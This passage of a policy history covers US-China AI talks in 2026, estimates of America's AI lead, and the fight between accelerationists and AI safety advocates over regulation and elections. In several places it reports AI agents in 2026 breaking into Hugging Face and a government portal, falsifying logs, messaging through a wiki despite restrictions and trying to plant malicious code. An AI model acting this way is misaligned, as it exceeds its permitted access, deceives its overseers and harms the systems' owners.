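The Trump administration, which had dropped the word "safety", then began talks with China about AI risks. Officials held the first session in September 2026, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the two sides. On 25 September, at the end of a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi Jinping announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.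 The White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said the next exchange would be held by November, as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported.

Trump and Xi described the subject differently. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi said at the White House that AI must always remain under human control. Three days after the announcement, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump has rejected international regulation of AI.

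Events earlier that year had given both governments a practical reason to talk. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and had tried to falsify the logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, pointed out that if such an agent broke into Chinese infrastructure, Washington would have no obvious way to convince Beijing that it was an accident. The problem would be worse under MAIM, because a government that expected sabotage would be quicker to mistake an accident for it.

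An incident channel is of little use until the two governments agree on what to report. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* collected several specialists' views. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, said that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the governments would then need a common threshold and technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought that the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

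People on the Chinese side also saw unfinished work. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary based partly on conversations with people involved in the talks, called for the November session to define what counts as a major risk, settle how quickly each side must report an incident, and bring in more countries. In a 2026 Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, Gilad Abiri proposed discussing what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent had similarly expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, which would revive part of the safety institute's original purpose through the Treasury.

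Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. No written statement released after the meeting mentions the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi publicly called for AI to stay under human control, which is much less specific. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put it in writing. Bessent's version is much broader, but it commits both governments to far less because nobody has said what counts as a major operation or as involvement.

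The two countries kept competing. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' rental of advanced chips in other countries, and two Chinese ministries objected. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, after Bessent had publicly faulted Lutnick's department for leaving a company off a trade blacklist. The Treasury had also led the talks with China, and Bessent saw no contradiction in doing both. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he describes the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

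UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next session, but it is unclear from public reports whether it took place. In early December the dialogue therefore consisted of one known meeting, a promised channel without published rules, and an unwritten understanding about military decisions. The two militaries had made more visible progress on older issues. Their officers discussed crisis communications in Washington in early November and dangerous encounters at sea and in the air in Shanghai later that month, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump and Xi planned to meet in Miami in mid-December.

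Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief and one of Washington's best-known specialists in competition with China, defended this diplomacy on 1 December. He said the United States wanted strategic stability and was not trying to strangle China or change its government, though it insisted on a favourable balance of power in Asia. Nitze too had combined a demand for strength with an interest in bargaining. But Colby was already in office when he said this, and the CPD of the 1970s had no comparable dialogue to support.

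### How far ahead the United States is

Bessent's argument assumes that there is a lead to keep. Estimates of its size differ mainly because they measure different things.

| What the estimate compares | Estimated American lead | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models on Epoch AI's index, since 2023 | 7 months on average, varying from 4 to 14 | Unreleased models, the number of chips, use by companies and armed forces |
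| Open and closed models, in a report by Britain's AI Security Institute | 4 to 8 months | The developers' nationality, and the same matters as above |
| Chinese and American chips, according to Bessent | "probably many years" | Foreign chips that Chinese developers already own, rent or smuggle |

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, published its estimate in January 2026. It combined the results of many tests into one scale and measured how long a Chinese model took to reach the level of the best earlier American model. The British institute, which had changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" in February 2025, published its range in December 2025. The range compares open models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, which their owners keep on their own computers. Chinese companies make many of the best open models, so the gap gives a rough idea of China's position,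 but it would also shrink if an American company released a better open model.

Measuring China's lag in months can mislead when the pace of progress changes. Suppose the best American model gains 12 points a year on some scale. A Chinese model seven months behind is then 7 points lower. If progress doubles to 24 points a year, the same seven months amount to 14 points, so China has fallen further behind in ability even though the lag in months is unchanged. The lag also can't be measured until a Chinese model has caught up with a particular American one, so the average since 2023 covers only gaps that have closed. It can only suggest how long the present gap will last.

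Public tests may also be a poor guide to each side's capabilities. American companies use some models internally before releasing them, which would make the real American lead larger, though Chinese companies can do the same. A developer can prepare a model for well-known tests, or train it on the answers of a rival's model, and so score better than its own research would allow. A country with more chips can run many more copies of a model, which matters for its economy and armed forces even if both countries' models are equally good.

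Still, these figures are better evidence than American analysts had about Soviet missiles. The analysts had to infer a missile's accuracy from a distance, whereas anyone can download a Chinese open model and test it. But the estimates provide no information about the models governments would most like to know about, because outsiders can't test them.

### The missile gap as a warning

Several writers have compared talk of an AI race with the missile gap. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, did so in a 2022 essay that advised people worried about AI to make sure a race exists before joining it. He gave two examples. Leo Szilard pressed for an American atomic bomb because he feared a German one, although Germany never came close to building it. Daniel Ellsberg worked on nuclear war plans at RAND in the belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles, and learned in 1961 that it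 had four ICBMs. Both men meant well, but each helped to speed up a race against an opponent that was barely competing.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, also at Cambridge, applied the point to China in 2025. He argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese state effort to reach superintelligence first, and that American companies and officials had used the supposed race to resist regulation. The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 gives him some support, since it is largely about using AI in factories, hospitals and public services. Americans who assume that Beijing must want superintelligence because American companies want it may be mirror-imaging, the error that Team B found in the CIA.

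The reply is that China's products show it is competing in AI. In January 2025 DeepSeek published a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost, which surprised many people in Washington who had thought China further behind. After the false alarm of the missile gap, American estimates were too low for years, so past false alarms do not rule out underestimating China now. McGuire argues that China is near enough to believe it can catch up, and that a government that believes this will compete whether or not superintelligence is its goal.

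The missile gap is therefore a weak comparison for the state of the technology. In 1960 Americans feared a Soviet lead that did not exist. In 2026 most of them say the United States leads, and public tests confirm it. The comparison is much stronger for claims about what Chinese leaders want, where the evidence resembles Team B's evidence on the Soviet Union: official plans, public speeches and purchases that could serve more than one purpose.

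Washington allows Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful but no longer leading chip, under licence. Bessent said in November 2026 that few orders had come, which he attributed to China's wish to build its own chips. A government rushing to reach superintelligence would presumably buy every good chip it could get. One that expected a long contest, and feared that Washington might cut off supplies, would accept slower progress now in return for independence later. The lack of orders is therefore evidence against a sprint, but it is consistent with either a patient rival or an unambitious one.

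## Accelerationists against AI safety regulation, 2022 to 2026

Most national-security experts accepted that advanced AI could be dangerous and argued about how to handle China. Accelerationists thought the AI safety network had exaggerated the danger with a rich donor's help. They also thought the rules it wanted would lead to deaths, protect big companies and leave a few people in control of the technology.

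### From an online movement to the White House

Effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", started in 2022 among pseudonymous writers on Twitter, who chose the name to mock effective altruism. The best known of them, "Beff Jezos", argued that life and civilisation grow by capturing more energy, that markets and technology speed this growth, and that people who try to steer it from above will fail and do damage. In December 2023 Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had founded a company to build AI hardware.

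Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has large investments in AI, brought similar ideas to a wealthier audience. According to a summary by the policy researcher Hausenloy (2025), he called the fear that AI will kill humanity a "category error" in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", arguing that AI is only mathematics and code running on computers. In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that October, he described deaths that AI could have prevented had it not been delayed as "a form of murder".

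Andreessen's manifesto was aimed at more than the safety network. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, point out that the manifesto lists "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "social responsibility" together under the heading "The Enemy". People who work on biased software or surveillance often disagree with the safety network, but Andreessen treated both groups as obstacles.

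In July 2024 the investors Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) set out a political programme in *The Little Tech Agenda*, which called bad government policy the greatest threat to technology startups. They endorsed Donald Trump the same month. Masnick (2026), a critic of the pair, doubts that they spoke for small companies, since Andreessen sat on the board of Meta. He is more struck by their complaint that President Biden and the head of the financial markets regulator would not meet them.

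In December 2023, seven months before the endorsement, Trump had promised to cancel Biden's AI order, so the two investors cannot take credit for the promise. Appointments and access are better evidence of their influence. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and podcast host, became the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in January 2025, and Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen Horowitz to work on AI policy at the White House. In February 2026 Bloomberg reported that White House officials called Andreessen Horowitz first when they considered any move on AI. A former official told Bloomberg that the firm's chief lobbyist could in practice veto proposed rules. The White House denied it, according to Spider's Web's *Nie rządzi żadną firmą, słucha się go Trump* (2026). Sacks gave up his post that spring but still co-chairs the President's council of science advisers, which includes Andreessen.

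In August 2025 investors and AI executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). It supports a single, light set of national AI rules that would override state laws. According to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), its affiliate Think Big supports Democrats, its affiliate American Mission supports Republicans, and its nonprofit, Build American AI, can run issue advertisements without naming its donors. The founders copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that spent heavily against hostile candidates in 2024 to make other politicians afraid to oppose the industry.

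### The case for speed

Accelerationists start with the harm done by delay. Suppose AI would help discover a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year. A rule that delays it by six months would lead to 50,000 deaths that the treatment would have prevented, and nobody could identify the victims. People blame regulators when a product kills someone but rarely when someone dies because a product came late, so regulators tend to be too cautious. Accelerationists often cite nuclear power because they believe exaggerated fears crippled the industry in the late twentieth century.

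Safety researchers can answer that if six months of extra testing lowered the chance of human extinction by 1 in 100,000, it would save 80,000 of the world's 8 billion people on average, which is more than the number who would die because of the delay. But this reasoning would justify almost any delay based on almost any small probability. The argument therefore depends on whether anyone can estimate such probabilities and whether delay lowers them at all.

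Accelerationists also fear concentrated power. If a government licenses only a few AI developers, those companies will decide what everyone else's AI may do, and a government that wants to censor its citizens will need to pressure only a few firms. Open models, which anyone can download and change, spread that power more widely. The safety network replies that a developer cannot recall an open model after someone finds a dangerous use for it. Deregulation alone would not fully prevent this concentration, because training costs already limit development of the most capable models to a few companies.

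Andreessen asked what testable hypothesis the pessimists had about catastrophe and what evidence would count against it. The question is fair, and a similar one exposed the weakness of Team B's thesis, which could explain away most contrary evidence. A pessimist can treat a model's misbehavior in a test as confirmation and its good behavior as a sign that it is hiding its aims. But some of the network's claims are testable, including the claim that capable systems will get around their restrictions when this helps them finish a task. Events in 2026 bore directly on that claim.

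The argument about incumbents is the most familiar to economists. Andreessen borrowed it from studies of Prohibition, when Baptists wanted to ban alcohol for moral reasons and bootleggers profited from the ban. A rule that costs $2 million a year to follow takes 0.02 per cent of revenue from a company that earns $10 billion and 40 per cent from one that earns $5 million. Sacks has accused Anthropic of being both the Baptist and the bootlegger. In August 2026 he attacked a plan for a federal body to test models before release, which he said Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan but detailed collection of his remarks, quotes him calling it "a DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences.

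His objection is strong against any system that makes companies wait for approval, since a large company can wait longer than a small one. It is weaker against laws that exempt small companies and require no approval, such as the main state bills.

### Whether the network inflated the threat

In May 2025 Sacks said that loss of control and mass unemployment were "legitimate things to worry about", but that people were hyping them far beyond the evidence. He accused Amodei of turning reasonable concerns into sensational headlines, citing a forecast that half of white-collar jobs would soon disappear. Amodei had told Axios that AI could eliminate half of *entry-level* white-collar jobs within one to five years. Sacks made the forecast sound more extreme than it was, though it was still alarming and Amodei had little evidence for its size or timing.

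Biological weapons are a better example for Sacks. In 2023 many people in the network warned that chatbots could help amateurs plan an attack. In January 2024 RAND published an experiment in which teams with a chatbot produced plans not significantly better than those of teams with only the internet. The warnings had gone beyond the evidence, though the result applies only to the much weaker models of that time. The study also counts against a cruder version of the charge, because RAND was receiving funding from Open Philanthropy when it published this finding, which made the danger look smaller.

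In a July 2024 essay, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists known for exposing exaggerated claims about AI products, argued that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. In their view, a forecaster can draw on past cases, a tested theory or personal judgment, but AI has never caused an extinction and there is no tested theory of how it would. Nor can forecasters show that their judgment of this risk is good, because a record of predicting elections and wars is little guide to how well they can predict something that has never happened.

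In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor set out a broader view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society a great deal, but slowly. Researchers may invent new methods quickly, but companies then have to turn these into products, and people and organisations have to learn to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest economic effects to take decades, which would give institutions time to adapt. They want governments to make society more resilient to many kinds of accidents and misuse. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

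Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Andreessen that the case for catastrophe is weak, but they disagree with him about what to do. They expect AI to bring the usual harms of a technology that companies deploy for profit, including inequality, and they think governments should deal with those harms.

On the evidence available in 2023, some of the network's warnings were threat inflation. The statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war gave no probability, so nobody could show it was false. But the comparison implied similar grounds for concern, when the case about AI rested mostly on argument and governments had already seen pandemics and nuclear explosions. As with the CPD, there is little sign that the people who gave the warnings were insincere.

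### Who paid for the experts

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices, federal departments and think tanks through a group called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Some of the fellows worked for committees that were considering AI rules. Critics told Politico that the fellows focused lawmakers on speculative disasters instead of present harms, and steered them towards licensing schemes that would suit the leading companies. They also pointed to Open Philanthropy's ties to AI companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic.

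Horizon replied that it took no position on policy and that its funders did not choose or direct the fellows. That may well be true, but a donor can influence policy without giving instructions. Team B's organisers only had to choose members who already held the view they wanted to hear. *Building the Epistemic Community of AI Safety*, a 2023 paper by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes how the field sustained itself through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. People who joined this way met others who shared their assumptions, and the same funders supported much of the work.

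In December 2023 Politico reported that industry was also funding AI fellows in Senate offices, with Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia contributing through a scientific association. Congress has few technical staff, so it tends to accept experts whom others fund. Philanthropy helps explain why the safety network had so many people ready when ChatGPT appeared, but not why their advice appealed to politicians who had ignored the subject a year earlier.

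The accelerationists' financial interests are larger and more direct. Andreessen Horowitz profits if AI companies grow quickly. In November 2025 the New York Times counted 708 technology investments that Sacks still held, and judged that 449 of them had ties to AI and could benefit from policies he supported. The government had granted him ethics waivers, and his spokeswoman said he had followed its rules. None of the CPD's founding directors ran a big missile or aircraft manufacturer, whereas the funders of both sides' campaigns over AI regulation own large parts of the companies that Congress might regulate.

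### California's bill and the fight over state laws

The first major contest was over SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored it. The bill covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 calculations. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor each year, but they would not have needed a licence. The state could have sued a company whose model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

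The California Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024, and the Assembly passed an amended version by 48 to 16 in August. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it, as did OpenAI, Google, Meta and several of California's Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Anthropic won changes to the bill and then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Some venture capitalists spread a claim that the bill could send startup founders to prison. The Brookings Institution listed this claim among several misrepresentations of the bill. It exaggerated a provision about lying to the state, so accelerationists were capable of threat inflation too.

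Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out expensive models, even though a smaller one might be just as dangerous in a hospital or a power grid. His objection was closer to a demand for different regulation than for none. Accelerationists helped create the opposition that made a veto easy, but the state's largest companies and Pelosi also opposed the bill, so nobody can say whether the accelerationists were decisive. Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a weaker bill by Wiener, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

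Opponents of such laws then turned to Congress. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's budget bill by 215 votes to 214, with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz tried to save the clause by tying it to broadband funding, and then by negotiating a five-year version with Senator Marsha Blackburn. She withdrew her support, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

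The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters voted for removal once they knew they had lost. The safety network deserves little credit for the result. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had objected, and Blackburn was mainly concerned about children and Tennessee musicians. The accelerationists had asked Congress to forbid state rules without offering any federal ones. *Failing the Future*, Leicht's sympathetic critique of their strategy from spring 2026, calls this "empty" preemption.

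After a second attempt in Congress failed, Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. In it he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. He also directed Sacks and the President's science adviser to draft a national law that would override the states. The order is easier to trace to the accelerationists than any other outcome in this period, because Sacks was one of them and held the office that promoted it. But a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. Later that month New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a safety law for the largest developers, which takes effect in January 2027.

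### The break-ins and the call to slow down

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to find out how an evaluation would grade them. Investigators later learned that other agents had exchanged messages through an old wiki despite restrictions, and had attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code to it.

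Safety researchers saw the Hugging Face attack as a failure of alignment, meaning that the agents did not share their developers' aims, and expected worse as agents learned to hide their reasoning. Many security engineers said it happened because a company had neglected basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan thought both had a point, and wrote that known methods would have prevented the attack but that controlling more capable agents will need new research. They wanted the law to make companies liable for what their agents do.

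The two also admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take simple precautions, had paid too little attention to dangers during testing, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They still thought the incidents supported their view that danger grows gradually, because the public learned about the rogue agents while the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks.

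The second half of that argument is weak. Investigators are most likely to catch the agents that hide badly, so the known cases are little evidence of how well others might hide. But assuming for that reason that others exist would repeat Team B's error about Soviet submarine detection.

Even so, the break-ins were the sort of evidence Andreessen had asked for. They confirmed that agents will evade controls to achieve a narrow goal, but did not show that an agent wanted power for itself or that people could not have stopped it.

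Pressure also came from inside the companies. At the end of July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI developers signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to the newsletter Latent Space, they came from nearly every leading developer except xAI. The letter warned that a good future with AI was "not guaranteed" and said the companies believed they might soon automate AI research. Zvi's *AI #179 Part 2* reproduces a reporter's notes in which Altman called the letter "very important". Accelerationists could not easily dismiss the signatories as fellows funded by philanthropists, because the employees built the systems and many owned shares in the companies.

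On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed giving independent evaluators desks, badges and nearly the same access as employees inside AI companies, and wanted the leading companies, and then governments, to coordinate on a slower pace. According to the Israeli news site Ynet, he also warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents might build a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that would take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a bold forecast, but by September 2027 anyone will be able to check whether the danger has arrived.

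| Person | Response to Amodei's essay |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed, but said that "pacing" did not mean stopping |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | Agreed |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Supported deliberate pacing, but not control by a handful of companies |
| Jack Dorsey, Block | Supported independent evaluation, opposed limits that the leading companies negotiate |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Opposed a slowdown |
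| Donald Trump | Called fears of AI destroying the world a "hoax" |

Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* and its companion article *Slow Down AI?* collected most of these responses. OpenAI was in an awkward position because Altman now supported a slower pace and federal safety rules, while the company's president, Greg Brockman, was one of the largest donors to Leading the Future.

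David Sacks told the frontier AI companies to "go ahead" and slow down. They could do so without a new law because they were the frontier, he wrote in a post quoted in The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*. He added that they already faced huge product-liability claims if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack, and that customers wanted reliable products anyway. If they insisted on regulation first, he would take it as a bid for regulatory capture or "an election-season psyop".

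This was a good challenge to companies that said their own work was dangerous, and OpenAI had paused some training that summer. But Sacks did not apply the same reasoning to countries. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that if American developers paused, China would "race ahead". A company that slows down alone also risks falling behind its competitors. Unless Sacks could explain why that risk is worse for a country, it is as strong a reason for a company not to pause alone.

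Others doubted Amodei's motives without sharing Sacks's politics. The investor Michael Burry thought talk of danger helped AI companies advertise themselves before selling shares. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. Karpf, who favours regulation, noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and objected to letting the industry police itself.

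Zvi reported in *AI #191* that, according to a leak in October, Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill that was similar to an existing proposal, the FRONTIER Act, but weaker. This is some evidence that Anthropic was not trying to crush its rivals with expensive rules, since it would then have had little reason to ask for lighter ones. The draft fits a more ordinary self-interest, in which a company supports regulation it can easily live with.

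On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The administration had already sent OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a draft of voluntary testing rules that summer, so Amodei's essay did not start the discussion. But two weeks after calling the fears a hoax, Trump endorsed outside audits, which the safety network had long wanted. The accord created no regulator and no legal duty that a court could enforce, so the accelerationists still avoided binding regulation, which mattered most to them.

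### The November 2026 elections

Leading the Future's first big target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. The attacks brought him attention and donors. They also drew in Public First, a rival network that supports stricter rules and has backing from Anthropic and Amodei.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
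| Spending on the 2026 elections | at least $54 million | more than $63 million, by its own count |
| Spending on Bores's primary | about $8 million against him | about $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

These figures come from a Bloomberg report, NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives a lower total of $79 million for AI super PACs, which covers only congressional races, while the larger figures include at least some spending on state races.

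Bores lost in June, and Leading the Future could claim its most important success. But money alone does not explain the result, because Public First had spent almost twice as much supporting Bores. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future's $8 million achieved nothing in that district if the aim was to keep supporters of regulation out of Congress. The spending may instead have been meant to frighten other politicians, but they had also seen that an attack could bring a candidate $15 million in help.

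The networks spent much less openly after that. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analysed federal records up to late October and found that the networks had put $50.7 million into primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores alone. Only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future mostly supported candidates in safe seats, so its 41 victories are a poor measure of its influence. Public First's success rate looks worse partly because it took more risks.

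Some of Leading the Future's donors also began to waver. Brockman cancelled a second gift of $25 million after protests from OpenAI's staff, and Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. Andreessen and Horowitz stayed, and during the cycle they gave $116 million to political causes of all kinds, mainly to help Republicans, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

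Leading the Future and a linked committee spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, more than they spent on any other contested race in the general election. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, whom the network had helped in their primaries, also lost. Most of these defeats were part of a national swing to the Democrats, and Republicans whom Public First supported lost too.

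Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cited another exit poll, in which 56 per cent called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote. But much of this anger was about electricity bills, jobs and construction near people's homes. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun described a public already sour on data centres colliding with safety advocates after the Hugging Face attack. Some of the allies the safety network gained in November 2026 had never worried about extinction, just as the mass audience that the nuclear freeze campaign gave the arms controllers in 1982 did not share all their ideas.

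The elections also changed who will write any federal AI law. Democrats won the House, and Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, won seats in Congress with Public First's help. Some of the candidates Leading the Future supported were unreliable. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI regulation.

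When the votes came in, Congress had passed neither a broad safety law nor a national override of state laws. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that any such law needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block one. The network's money may help it find those 41, though Congress had failed to pass AI bills for years before the network existed. But the network also needs 60 votes to override the state laws that its donors most want to remove.
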